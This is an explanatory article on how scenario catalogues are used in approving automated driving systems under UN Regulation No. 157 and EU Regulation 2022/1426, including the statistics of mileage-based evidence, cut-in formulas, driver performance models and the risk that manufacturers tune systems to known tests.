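# Scenario catalogues in the approval of automated driving, and the risk of overfitting to them

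## Type approval, driving scenarios and the reason for catalogues

A scenario catalogue is a list of traffic situations for testing an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is active. In a typical entry, the cut-in, a car from the next lane moves into the gap ahead of an automated vehicle on a motorway, and the automated vehicle has to brake in time. In the European Union, and in other countries that apply United Nations vehicle rules, a public authority decides before sale whether an ADS is safe enough, based partly on how it handles such situations. Developers who know the catalogue can improve a system's results on it without making the system better in the traffic the catalogue represents, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

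### From a description to a test run

Engineers can discuss a scenario described only as "a car cuts in on the motorway", but a simulator or test track cannot run it until someone specifies each car's speed and the gap between them. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed three levels of detail for describing scenarios, and later work on scenario testing has largely kept their names for these levels.

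A functional scenario describes the situation in words. A logical scenario describes it with measurable quantities and gives each one a range. For the cut-in, an engineer might set the automated vehicle's speed at 60 to 130 km/h, the other car's speed at up to 40 km/h less, and the gap between them at 5 to 60 metres. A concrete scenario fixes every quantity at one value, which is necessary to run it. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) defines a logical scenario with n parameters as a space V₁ × … × Vₙ, where each V is the range of one parameter, and a concrete scenario as a single point in that space. Adding a pass/fail rule turns the scenario into a test case.

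Two runs of the same logical scenario can differ greatly in difficulty, depending on which point the tester picks. If the gap is 25 metres and the other car is 30 km/h slower, the automated vehicle has three seconds before contact, and moderate braking avoids the collision. If the gap is 10 metres and the difference is 40 km/h, contact comes after 0.9 seconds. A system that needs half a second to react then has 4.4 metres left in which to lose the whole difference in speed. Braking cannot prevent this collision, because it would take a deceleration of about 14 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road.

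Menzel and colleagues wanted three levels because experts looking for hazards at the start of a project discuss them in ordinary language, engineers writing technical requirements need ranges, and test benches need fixed values so that runs are repeatable. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) notes that a carmaker has since used the scheme to derive logical scenarios for a motorway lane keeping system from UN Regulation No. 157. Engineers can also go from concrete scenarios to logical ones. A cut-in that a test car records on the road is a concrete scenario, and *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) shows how to file it under the logical scenario whose ranges contain its values. Scenario databases depend on this step.

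The scenarios on the list depend on what the system is for. With lane centring or adaptive cruise control, a human driver still supervises. An ADS steers, brakes, accelerates and signals by itself, but usually only within an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. The UN's draft rules of January 2026 require manufacturers to describe the ODD's geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A system for parking garages may need no scenarios with rain. Accordingly, the EU's 2022 rule requires a minimum set of traffic scenarios where they are relevant to the system's ODD, as *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues,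 2023) points out.

### Type approval and self-certification

That EU rule, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), governs type approval. Type approval is a public authority's permission, given before sale, for every vehicle built to one design. The authority, or a technical service testing on its behalf, examines the design, and the manufacturer can then build any number of vehicles to it. In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They include a type-approval rule, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists as UN Regulation No. 185.

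In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and sell them without an authority's approval, as ETSC's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* explains. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal safety agency, writes the standards, checks compliance afterwards and can order recalls. Its published test procedures govern the agency's own compliance tests, as NHTSA (2020) restated in a formal notice. The American Automotive Policy Council, the carmakers' lobby, adds that the agency can select new vehicles at random, and argues that this gives manufacturers a reason to build in a margin above the requirement. The lobby has an interest in defending the system, but the incentive it describes is plausible. For automated driving, Sidley found no federal regulation comparable to the EU's as of March 2026.

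An approval authority has the harder job in one respect, because it must decide before the public has used the vehicle. But both systems create pressure to publish tests in advance, which also lets manufacturers prepare for them. American law requires objective, measurable standards so that a manufacturer can work out for itself whether it complies. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), another industry association, complained that parts of the draft UN text were too unclear for that.

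### Why counting kilometres fails

The most direct evidence of safety would be a record of driving without serious harm, but the record would have to be so long that it would be difficult to collect.

Suppose that a system has a fixed probability p of a fatal crash on any given mile. The chance that it completes n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Someone who has watched n clean miles cannot conclude that p is zero, only that p is probably not large, since a large p would have made such a run unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the clean run would have had just a 5% chance:

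(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if no event occurs in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, so a thousand trials without an event show that the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. Medical researchers use the same reasoning. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), for small trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes 3/n as the figure drug regulators expect for a side effect that no trial patient had.

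*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, applied this arithmetic to cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives an n of about 275 million miles (440 million kilometres), driven without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the required distance to roughly 435 million miles.

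This only shows that the system is probably no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to show that its fatality rate was 20% lower than the human one, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. That would take the same 100 cars about five centuries.

The argument is much weaker for lesser harms. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a vehicle matches the human rate. Companies have since driven far enough to make such comparisons. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its benchmark for human drivers. This evidence comes from vehicles already in service, so an authority that must decide whether to approve a vehicle before it is sold does not have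 it.

The formula also assumes that p stays the same over all n miles, but a software update can change it. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) notes that a new version may perform differently from the one that drove the crash-free miles. Suppose the developer of RAND's imaginary fleet released an update every month. Each version would drive about 1.8 million miles, and a month without a fatality would show only that its fatality rate was probably below 164 per 100 million miles, 150 times the human rate. A developer can argue that a small change leaves most of the system's behaviour as it was, so some of the old evidence still applies. Mileage alone can't support that argument, which needs an engineering analysis of the change.

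### What a catalogue offers instead

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers needed other methods alongside road driving, and named scenario testing as one of them. Its main attraction is that testers can stage a dangerous cut-in rather than wait for one. Suppose a certain kind of hard cut-in happens once every 100,000 km. A test vehicle would have to drive 100 million km to meet 1,000 of them. A simulator can produce all 1,000 on demand, and if none ends in a collision, the rule of three puts the system's failure rate in such cut-ins below 0.3%. Multiplying that rate by the frequency of the cut-ins gives at most one such collision per 33 million km. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, proposed a similar calculation for MUSICC, a prototype catalogue for type approval. Assessors would combine the severity of the outcomes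 in each functional scenario with an estimate of how often vehicles meet it.

Listed tests are also repeatable. An engineer can rerun a failed cut-in with every value unchanged to see whether a repair worked, and after a software update the whole list can be rerun in simulation at far less cost than driving another 275 million miles. A common list is also fairer to manufacturers, because all of them are tested in the same situations. Developers of driverless taxis operate in a few chosen areas, so one company's crash-free miles may come from easier streets than another's. Myers and Saigol wanted the pass and fail rules to be fair, clear and objective, and public enough for developers and citizens to trust them.

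Anyone who relies on such a list makes two assumptions. The first is that the list represents real traffic. In the example, the figure of 33 million km holds only if the 1,000 simulated cut-ins have the same mix of speeds, gaps, vehicles and weather as real ones, and it covers no danger other than cut-ins. Neurohr and colleagues give several reasons why a list may not be representative. Experts who write scenarios from their own knowledge cannot guarantee that the set is complete. Those who extract scenarios from recorded traffic have to argue that their recording locations are typical of the ODD. Traffic also changes after the list is finished, as new kinds of vehicle appear and human drivers adjust to automated ones.

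The other assumption is that passing the listed tests predicts how the system behaves in situations that are not listed. Testers cannot run every value in a continuous range, so they pick some and assume that the system behaves much the same in between. This is reasonable for the physics of braking, since a gap of 24 metres is only slightly harder than one of 25. It is less safe for the software that recognises objects in camera images because, as Neurohr and colleagues note, a minor change in the input can make a machine-learning system misclassify it. Schütt and colleagues describe experiments in which Mori and colleagues tested a neural network for perception on a grid of parameter values and used the results to estimate its behaviour between the grid points. A finer grid reduced the errors only down to a certain spacing, and the network still had isolated failures that a tester could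 easily miss.

### Overfitting to a known list

Both assumptions become harder to defend once developers start working from the list. Similarly, a pupil who would score five out of ten on any exam paper of a given difficulty might get hold of one a week before the exam and then score nine on it. The pupil may have learned the subject, and would also score nine on a fresh paper, or may have learned only the answers to this one, and would still score five on another. The examiner cannot tell which happened from the score on the first paper, because it is nine in both cases.

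The second outcome is overfitting to the catalogue, where a system improves on the listed tests but the improvement does not carry over to the situations they represent. This can happen without cheating. A development team that runs the listed cut-ins every night and fixes whatever fails is doing ordinary engineering. Many of its fixes will also help on real motorways, but some may help only at the speeds and gaps on the list.

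The rule of three applies only to trials that were not used to develop the system. A team that keeps adjusting its software until all 1,000 listed cut-ins end without a collision will get that result whatever the failure rate is in other cut-ins, so the bound of 0.3% no longer follows.

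## How UN Regulation No. 157 tests a lane keeping system

UN Regulation No. 157 was the first UN rule that let authorities approve a system that takes over the whole driving task for part of a journey. It applies to automated lane keeping systems (ALKS), which steer, brake and accelerate on a motorway while the driver does something else, and alert the driver to take over when they reach their limits. The regulation lists the types of situation in which the authority will test the system, but the authority chooses the exact speeds and gaps, which makes the test harder to prepare for than a fixed list of runs. A manufacturer can still calculate in advance, for most speeds and gaps the authority might choose, whether the system will be required to avoid the collision.

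### Where the regulation applies, and to which cars

The regulation took effect in January 2021. An automated lane keeping system (ALKS) may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. At first it could drive no faster than 60 km/h, which in practice limited it to traffic jams. The 01 series of amendments, which has applied since 4 January 2023, raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed the system to change lanes (United Nations, *UN Regulation No. 157*, 2023). A system that drives faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself when the driver fails to take over, so that it can stop on the hard shoulder instead of in moving traffic.

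Few cars have received approval. Germany's motor transport authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot at the end of 2021, and the company sold it in the S-Class and the electric EQS. BMW followed with Personal Pilot L3 in the 7 Series. Both are Level 3 systems, meaning they do the driving but may hand it back to the driver.

Both companies have now dropped these systems from their newest models. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the S-Class it launched in January 2026 and the facelifted EQS because customers seldom used it, according to the Chinese news report *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (凤凰网, 2026). The report says the system worked only in congested motorway traffic, in daylight and good weather, on roads with a high-precision map, and cost German buyers €5,000 to €9,000. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW does not offer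 its system on the facelifted 7 Series, citing weak demand, but is still developing the technology. These reasons are commercial and are not evidence of how safe the systems were. But with so few of these cars on the road, there is little driving experience to check the regulation's tests against.

The UN has continued to amend the rule. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) describes a supplement, adopted by 37 votes to none, that limits regular lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a further proposal to exempt an ALKS already approved under the new general regulation for automated driving. Neither changes the collision rules or the driver models described below.

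### Three critical scenarios and the duty to avoid a collision

Annex 3 of the regulation describes three situations in which an ALKS might be unable to avoid a collision. One is the cut-in. In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead suddenly leaves the lane and exposes whatever was in front of it, such as a stationary car. In a deceleration, the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes.

The main text sets a duty for two of these. The system must be able to stop before a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates. It must also avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in and left less than the minimum following distance. At 60 km/h this distance is 1.6 seconds of driving, or 26.7 metres.

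Cut-ins need a more careful rule because some of them leave no room for any vehicle to stop. Paragraph 5.2.5.2 sets the limit using the time to collision (TTC), the time until the two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speeds. The system must avoid the collision when

TTC > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference between the two speeds. The formula describes a vehicle that reacts for 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². During the reaction the gap shrinks by 0.35 × v_rel, and braking away the speed difference uses up another v_rel² / (2 × 6). Adding the two distances and dividing by v_rel gives the formula.

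Suppose the ALKS vehicle is driving at 60 km/h and the other car cuts in at 40 km/h. The difference is 5.56 m/s, so the limit is 5.56/12 + 0.35, or about 0.81 seconds. At that speed difference, this is a gap of 4.5 metres. If the gap is larger, the system must avoid the collision.

| Speed difference | Limit for time to collision | Corresponding gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.58 s | 1.6 m |
| 20 km/h | 0.81 s | 4.5 m |
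| 40 km/h | 1.28 s | 14.2 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.74 s | 29.0 m |
| 80 km/h | 2.20 s | 48.9 m |

The limit depends only on the difference in speed, so it is also 4.5 metres when the cars are driving at 130 and 110 km/h. Of the two cut-ins worked through earlier, the system must avoid a collision in the one with a 25-metre gap and a 30 km/h difference, since it leaves three seconds before a collision and the limit is about one. The cut-in with a 10-metre gap and a 40 km/h difference leaves 0.9 seconds, less than the limit of 1.28, so the formula does not require the system to avoid a collision.

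The formula also requires the other car's sideways movement to have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the measurement starts, which is when the car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The other car must also hold its speed, so the formula does not cover a driver who cuts in and then brakes. In cases that the specific rules leave open, the system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The authority may use two performance models in Annex 3 as guidance on what such a driver could do.

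### Performance model 1: a driver who reacts to a threshold

A performance model describes mathematically how a competent and careful driver would behave. If the modelled driver would avoid a collision in simulation, the collision counts as preventable and the ALKS should avoid it too. Otherwise it counts as unpreventable, although the regulation notes that an ALKS may sometimes do better than the human standard.

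Model 1 divides the driver's response to a cut-in into stages. Cars normally wander a little within their lane, so the driver does not react until the other car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk, and sees a danger only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds. Another 0.75 seconds pass before braking begins. Braking then builds over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop on a dry road.

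These numbers are enough to calculate by hand which collisions the model counts as preventable. With the cars at 60 and 40 km/h, the gap shrinks by 6.4 metres during the 1.15 seconds before braking starts, 2.9 metres while the braking builds up and 0.7 metres at full braking, for a total of 10 metres. Leaving aside the time the other car takes to move across, a collision is therefore preventable if the gap is more than about 10 metres when that car begins to leave its lane. This figure cannot be compared directly with the 4.5 metres in the binding rule, which is measured later, when the other car's wheel is already over the line.

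For a cut-out, model 1 uses the same wandering distance and evaluation time, and the situation counts as dangerous when the following distance is 2 seconds or less. For a deceleration, the 0.4-second evaluation time begins when the vehicle ahead brakes harder than 5 m/s².

### Performance model 2: a driver who anticipates

Model 2 represents a driver who anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it. For a cut-in, it first checks whether the two cars' paths will cross. The other car must be ahead, slower and moving towards the ALKS vehicle's lane, and it must get there before the ALKS vehicle has driven past. Suppose each car is 4.5 metres long, they are 1.6 metres apart sideways and 30 metres apart lengthways, and the other car is drifting across at 1 m/s. It will arrive in 1.6 seconds. If the ALKS vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h and the other car at 40 km/h, the ALKS vehicle needs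 about 7 seconds to pass it completely, so there is a risk.

The model then calculates two numbers between 0 and 1, which the regulation calls fuzzy safety metrics. "Fuzzy" here means that a situation can be partly unsafe instead of only safe or unsafe. The Proactive Fuzzy Surrogate Safety Metric (PFS) measures whether the ALKS vehicle could stop in time if the other car suddenly braked at 7 m/s². It compares the actual gap with two distances, where v₁ is the speed of the ALKS vehicle, v₂ that of the other car, and 0.75 seconds the reaction time:

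d_safe = 0.75 v₁ + v₁²/(2 × 4) − v₂²/(2 × 7) + 2

d_unsafe = 0.75 v₁ + v₁²/(2 × 6) − v₂²/(2 × 7)

The safe distance assumes comfortable braking at 4 m/s² and leaves 2 metres between the stopped cars. The unsafe distance assumes the model's maximum braking of 6 m/s² and leaves nothing. Between these limits the metric rises in a straight line:

PFS = (d_safe + 2 − gap) / (d_safe − d_unsafe)

At 60 and 40 km/h, d_safe is 40.4 metres and d_unsafe is 26.8 metres. With a gap of 30 metres, PFS is 12.4/13.6, or about 0.91.

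The Critical Fuzzy Surrogate Safety Metric (CFS) measures whether the cars are already on course to collide, and drops the assumption that the other car will brake. If the ALKS vehicle is holding its speed, it closes the gap by 4.2 metres during the reaction time. It then needs another 3.9 metres to match the other car's speed by braking comfortably, or 2.6 metres by braking as hard as it can. CFS is therefore 1 for gaps below 6.7 metres and 0 for gaps over 8.0 metres, including a gap of 30 metres.

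When CFS is 0, the modelled driver brakes at PFS × 4 m/s², or about 3.7 m/s² in this example. When CFS is above 0, the driver brakes at between 4 and 6 m/s². In both cases, braking starts after the 0.75-second reaction time and builds up at 12.65 m/s³. For cut-outs and decelerations, the model skips the sideways check because the vehicle or obstacle ahead is already in the lane.

The driver in model 1 brakes later in the same cut-in. With a gap of 30 metres the time to collision is 5.4 seconds, far above the model's threshold of 2 seconds, so the driver does nothing until the gap is down to 11 metres and then brakes hard. Both drivers avoid this collision, but in tighter situations the difference in timing can decide whether a collision counts as preventable.

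### How much the choice of model matters

De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), of the Dutch research institute TNO, measured the effect of that choice in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*. They selected 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs and 482 decelerations from drone recordings of German motorways. They then replaced the following car with a simulated driver and ran each scenario ten times, with initial following distances from 2 seconds down to 0.2 seconds. The simulated drivers included model 1, model 2 and a simple controller based on the cut-in formula. When the time to collision falls below the limit, this controller brakes at 6 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.35 seconds.

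| Scenario | Simulated runs | Collisions, model 1 | Collisions, model 2 | Collisions, cut-in formula alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 3,620 | 538 | 387 | 349 |
| Cut-out | 8,190 | 65 | 23 | 195 |
| Deceleration | 4,820 | 1,303 | 15 | 2,202 |

An authority relying on a driver model could excuse any collision that the modelled driver would also have had. In cut-ins, an authority using model 1 could excuse 39% more collisions than one using model 2. The gap is far wider for decelerations, but that figure is a weaker guide to the regulation. De Gelder and Op den Camp triggered model 1 by the time to collision, whereas the regulation's text starts the timing when the car ahead brakes harder than 5 m/s². Many of the runs also began with following distances much shorter than an ALKS would keep. Even so, the models give different results for what a skilled and attentive driver can do, although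 all are meant to represent one. De Gelder and Op den Camp concluded that establishing a true human baseline needs more research.

De Gelder and Op den Camp mainly studied the quantities the regulation uses to describe a scenario. In the regulation's cut-in, the other car keeps a constant speed and moves sideways at a constant rate, but real drivers speed up and slow down as they merge. The researchers ran each recorded manoeuvre as it happened and again simplified to the regulation's quantities, then compared the outcomes. For cut-ins, adding the other car's average acceleration generally brought the outcomes closer together. For decelerations, a modelled driver who failed in the recorded manoeuvre often passed in the simplified one.

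A simulation that varies only these quantities can therefore be easier than the traffic it represents, however many values the tester tries. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommended an amendment requiring a justification for the chosen quantities. The track tests already partly address the problem. They require cutting-in vehicles that accelerate and brake as well as ones at constant speed, and they suggest a realistic speed profile from recorded driving for the vehicle ahead.

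### The track tests and the road test

Annex 5 sets out the track tests largely as functional scenarios, each with a list of variants that the authority must include.

| Track test | What the system must do | Variants required (selection) |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | Stay in its lane and drive steadily | Car and motorcycle ahead; vehicle ahead swerving; vehicle close alongside |
| Blocked lane | Avoid a collision with an obstacle or road user | Stationary car, motorcycle and pedestrian; pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h; partly blocked lane; several obstacles in a row; a bend |
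| Following | Keep its distance and avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes | Whole speed range; constant and varying speeds; braking at 6 m/s² or more to a standstill |
| Cut-in | Avoid a collision up to the limit set by the cut-in rule | Different gaps, speed differences and sideways speeds; avoidable and unavoidable collisions |
| Cut-out | Avoid an obstacle that appears when the vehicle ahead swerves | Stationary car, motorcycle and pedestrian; several obstacles in a row |
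| Field of view | Detect other road users within the range the manufacturer declared | Motorcycles and pedestrians at the outer edge of the next lane |
| Lane changing, if the system can do it | Change lanes without unreasonable risk | Vehicle approaching from behind; vehicle alongside; another vehicle moving into the same space |
| Harmless object | Make no emergency stop | Manhole lid or small branch, with and without a vehicle ahead |

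Manufacturers may use simulation to support their safety argument, especially for situations that are hard to stage, but it cannot replace the physical tests.

Once the system has passed on the track, the authority tests it in ordinary traffic under Annex 6. The drive must include changes of speed limit, vehicles merging from an entry lane, a heavy vehicle ahead, vehicles leaving the lane, and at least ten approaches to stop-and-go traffic. The testers also try to switch the system on where it should not activate, such as in a town, and override it with the steering wheel and each pedal. Tunnels, roadworks, toll stations and approaching emergency vehicles are only recommended. The most dangerous item on the list, a vehicle squeezing into a gap that is too small, is also only recommended. If a recommended situation does not occur within 16 hours of testing, the manufacturer supplies evidence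 from its own tests.

The road test must last at least 5 hours in heavy congestion, plus another 10 in free-flowing traffic for systems that can drive in it. If a system completes all 15 hours without an incident, the rule of three implies only that incidents probably happen less often than once every 5 hours. The test can reveal clumsy or unlawful driving, such as braking for no reason or ignoring a speed limit, but it provides almost no information about how often the system crashes. Annex 6 presents it mainly as a check on normal operation.

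### Who chooses what

The manufacturer first declares the system's boundaries, such as its maximum speed and the range of its sensors. Within those boundaries, the approval authority chooses the parameters of each track test, including the speed of the ALKS vehicle, the type and position of the target and the curvature of the lane. It also chooses the route, time of day and conditions for the road test. The authority's technical service may carry out the track tests or watch the manufacturer carry them out.

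The authority must include tests of "difficult" cases and of unavoidable collisions where a critical scenario contains them. Difficult cases are those in which braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent a collision. Tests with an unavoidable collision are useful because a system might switch off or change its strategy unreasonably once its software calculates that it will crash. The regulation forbids this, though the manufacturer may demonstrate compliance with documents if the authority agrees.

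The authority also decides how to classify difficulty. Annex 5 offers a method for each performance model, and the two methods do not always give the authority the same tests to choose from. Under the method for model 1, a scenario is difficult if it needs braking of at least 5 m/s² and unavoidable if even 7.6 m/s² is not enough. The annex's calculation with this model finds no difficult or unavoidable deceleration scenarios, so an authority that follows it has none to include. The method for model 2 uses the fuzzy metrics. A cut-in is easy if PFS is at most 0.85, difficult if CFS is at least 0.9, and medium in between. The cut-in at 60 and 40 km/h with a 30-metre gap is medium because its PFS was 0.91 and its CFS was 0.

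The authority may also go beyond the listed tests, which are a minimum under the regulation. The regulation's suggested additions include faded lane markings, a driver on the wrong side of the road and a person directing traffic. The pass and fail criteria apply to any combination of parameters within the system's declared boundaries, so a manufacturer cannot object that an unusual combination has no agreed standard. Separately, the authority audits the manufacturer's safety documentation, which has to cover untested conditions.

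### How well this protects against tuning

A manufacturer would gain very little by tuning its software to individual test runs. In steps of 1 km/h and 1 metre, the ranges given earlier for a logical cut-in scenario produce about 160,000 concrete scenarios, even without varying the sideways speed, the type of vehicle or the bend in the road. Software that worked in only a few hundred of them would probably fail in those the authority chose to test.

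The manufacturer does not need to guess that choice, because it can calculate the required result for all 160,000. The cut-in formula takes one line of code. The regulation gives the parameters of both performance models and links to open-source software for model 2 from the European Commission's research centre. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) restates model 2 in full and notes that the 2-metre safety distance enters the PFS calculation twice, which is easy to miss. Counting it only once in the example above would lower PFS from 0.91 to 0.77 and move the cut-in from medium to easy. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) supplies concrete scenarios for this regulation, drawn from recorded traffic, in standard simulator formats, so developers do not have to build them from scratch.

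A manufacturer can thus find the exact boundary between the collisions its system must avoid and those it is allowed to have, and tune the software to just meet the requirement. This is largely what the regulation is for. A system that brakes in time for every combination of speed and gap has a real ability, and engineers can see from the public boundary how good it has to be. But the tuning may improve only what the formula measures.

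The formula-based controller in de Gelder and Op den Camp's study suggests how large that risk could be, although they did not build it for this purpose. In cut-ins it had 349 collisions, fewer than either performance model, but its time to collision fell below one second in 2,249 of 3,620 runs, compared with 457 for model 1 and 205 for model 2. It avoided crashes by braking at the last moment, which leaves no margin if the road is wet or the other driver also brakes. When the vehicle ahead braked, which the cut-in formula was not written for, the controller crashed in 46% of runs. No authority should approve such a system, because the regulation has separate rules for braking vehicles and also requires anticipatory driving, but the rules cover this weakness only because someone thought to list it.

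The choice of speeds and gaps mainly tests the software that decides when to brake, and is a weaker check on the software that recognises what is ahead. The track tests commonly use dummy cars and pedestrians built to published international standards, and a manufacturer can buy the same dummies and train its perception software on them. An authority can counter this by using real vehicles or less familiar targets. The regulation allows both, and mentions very small vehicles and plastic bodywork that radar detects poorly, but does not require them.

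Because the test track is unlike a motorway, a system may fail to switch on there until engineers alter its map data. The regulation permits such changes if they do not affect the result and the test report documents them. It permits no changes to the driving systems for the road test, so the authority can compare the vehicle's behaviour in both places.

How much the tests reveal also depends on how many the authority runs, and Annex 5 sets no number for cut-ins. If an authority picked 20 cut-ins at random from the permitted range and the system passed them all, the rule of three would put the failure rate in that range below about 15%. Deliberately difficult tests can reveal more per run, but only about the kinds of difficulty the authority had in mind. The test report also records the parameters so that others can repeat the tests. A manufacturer that returns to the same authority with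 a new model can therefore expect to know which parameters the authority chose last time.

Two authorities may also choose tests of different severity, and an approval from one country counts in the others that apply the regulation. In 2026 the UN's working party on automated vehicles approved a proposal that, according to GlobalAutoRegs, would require an authority, at least 30 days before granting an approval, to inform the authorities of the other countries where the system can operate. Those authorities could then comment on how the first authority interprets the regulation.

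## From listed scenarios to safety cases in EU and UN rules

A motorway lane keeping system drives on one kind of road, so a short list of scenarios can represent much of what it encounters. A driverless shuttle in a town also encounters junctions, cyclists, police officers directing traffic and children stepping out between parked cars, and it has no driver to take over. The EU's rule for driverless vehicles therefore lists scenarios and requires the manufacturer to add to them. The UN's 2026 rules rely even more on the manufacturer, who selects the scenarios and defends the selection in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is free of unreasonable risk in its ODD.

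### Which vehicles the EU rule covers

The European Commission adopted Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 in August 2022 for vehicles that drive themselves without a driver's supervision. It covers cars, buses, vans and trucks in three uses. The first is carrying people or goods within a predefined area, such as a business park. The second is hub-to-hub driving, on a predefined route with a fixed start and end. The third is automated valet parking, where a car parks itself in a car park after the driver gets out. None of these uses includes a private car that could drive itself anywhere.

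Manufacturers can sell such vehicles under a small-series scheme, which exempts them from some vehicle rules as long as no more than 1,500 vehicles of one type are registered in the EU each year. The Commission planned to adopt the requirements for unlimited series by July 2024 but began lifting the limit only in March 2026, starting with valet parking.

### The listed scenarios

Many of the scenarios on the regulation's minimum list come with numerical limits. A manufacturer uses those that fit its ODD.

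| Listed scenario | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Lane change | As in UN Regulation No. 157 |
| Turning and crossing | Leave traffic with right of way enough room to react in 1.5 s and brake at no more than 3 m/s² |
| Vehicle ahead brakes | Avoid a collision even if it brakes as hard as it can, unless another vehicle has cut in |
| Vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian enters the lane | Avoid a collision if the time to collision is above a set limit |
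| Pedestrian or cyclist crosses the road | At up to 60 km/h, avoid pedestrians walking at up to 5 km/h and cyclists riding at up to 15 km/h; if an object hid them from view, reduce the impact speed by at least 20 km/h |
| Motorway entry and exit | Adapt to the speed of traffic, signal, and do not slow down needlessly before the exit |
| Toll station | Choose the right gate and keep to the speed limit |
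| Valet parking | Relevant scenarios from the list, adapted to low speed and poor visibility, with special attention to children and prams |

The turning rule protects other drivers from having to brake hard for the automated vehicle. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 3 m/s², a car approaching at 50 km/h needs about 53 metres to stop, so a shuttle should not turn across its path when the car is closer than that.

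The limit for cut-ins works like the one in No. 157 but assumes a faster response, so at a speed difference of 20 km/h it is 0.71 seconds instead of 0.81. Buses with standing or unbelted passengers have a much looser limit, because the regulation assumes they brake at only 2.4 m/s² when a vehicle cuts in. At a difference of 60 km/h, such a bus has to avoid the collision only if the vehicle cutting in is more than about 60 metres ahead, compared with 27 metres for other automated vehicles. For pedestrians and cyclists, the regulation assumes braking at 6 m/s² whoever is on board.

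These limits apply in all weather. No vehicle can brake at 6 m/s² on packed snow, so a manufacturer has to make the system drive more slowly there or exclude snow from the ODD.

The regulation allows manufacturers and authorities to use Euro NCAP test scenarios as guidance for crossing pedestrians and cyclists. Euro NCAP, the consumer programme that gives new cars star ratings, publishes its test protocols, so manufacturers already know them in detail. A manufacturer may also depart from the listed parameters if it documents its own assumptions, shows that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk, and supports this with data from vehicles in service.

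### How a manufacturer extends the list

The manufacturer must also generate scenarios for reasonably foreseeable critical situations in its ODD that the list leaves out, including technical failures. It has to document its method, which must follow the principles in an appendix to the regulation.

Suppose a company wants approval for a shuttle that carries visitors around a hospital site. Its engineers start from the ODD and list every object the shuttle might meet and what each could do. The appendix gives a sample table with vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, animals, debris and objects such as shopping carts. The hospital team might add ambulances, wheelchair users and a patient on a trolley. They then write down a suitable response to each event. For example, if a pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk, the shuttle should yield, slow down or stop. This produces a set of nominal scenarios,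 which describe the ordinary situations of the site at the functional or logical level.

Critical scenarios are rarer and more dangerous. The team can find them by pushing nominal scenarios to extremes, such as by having the pedestrian step out in heavy rain in front of an oncoming ambulance. It can also use a formal hazard analysis, in which experts work out how the system could misjudge a situation even when every part works. For failure scenarios, the team assumes that something breaks, for example that a camera goes dark as the shuttle enters a junction.

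Finally, the engineers choose values for speeds, distances and other quantities, and support them with evidence such as recorded traffic or accident data. The appendix warns against stopping at values already found in databases. If the fastest wheelchair in the engineers' recordings was moving at 8 km/h, they should still consider a faster one.

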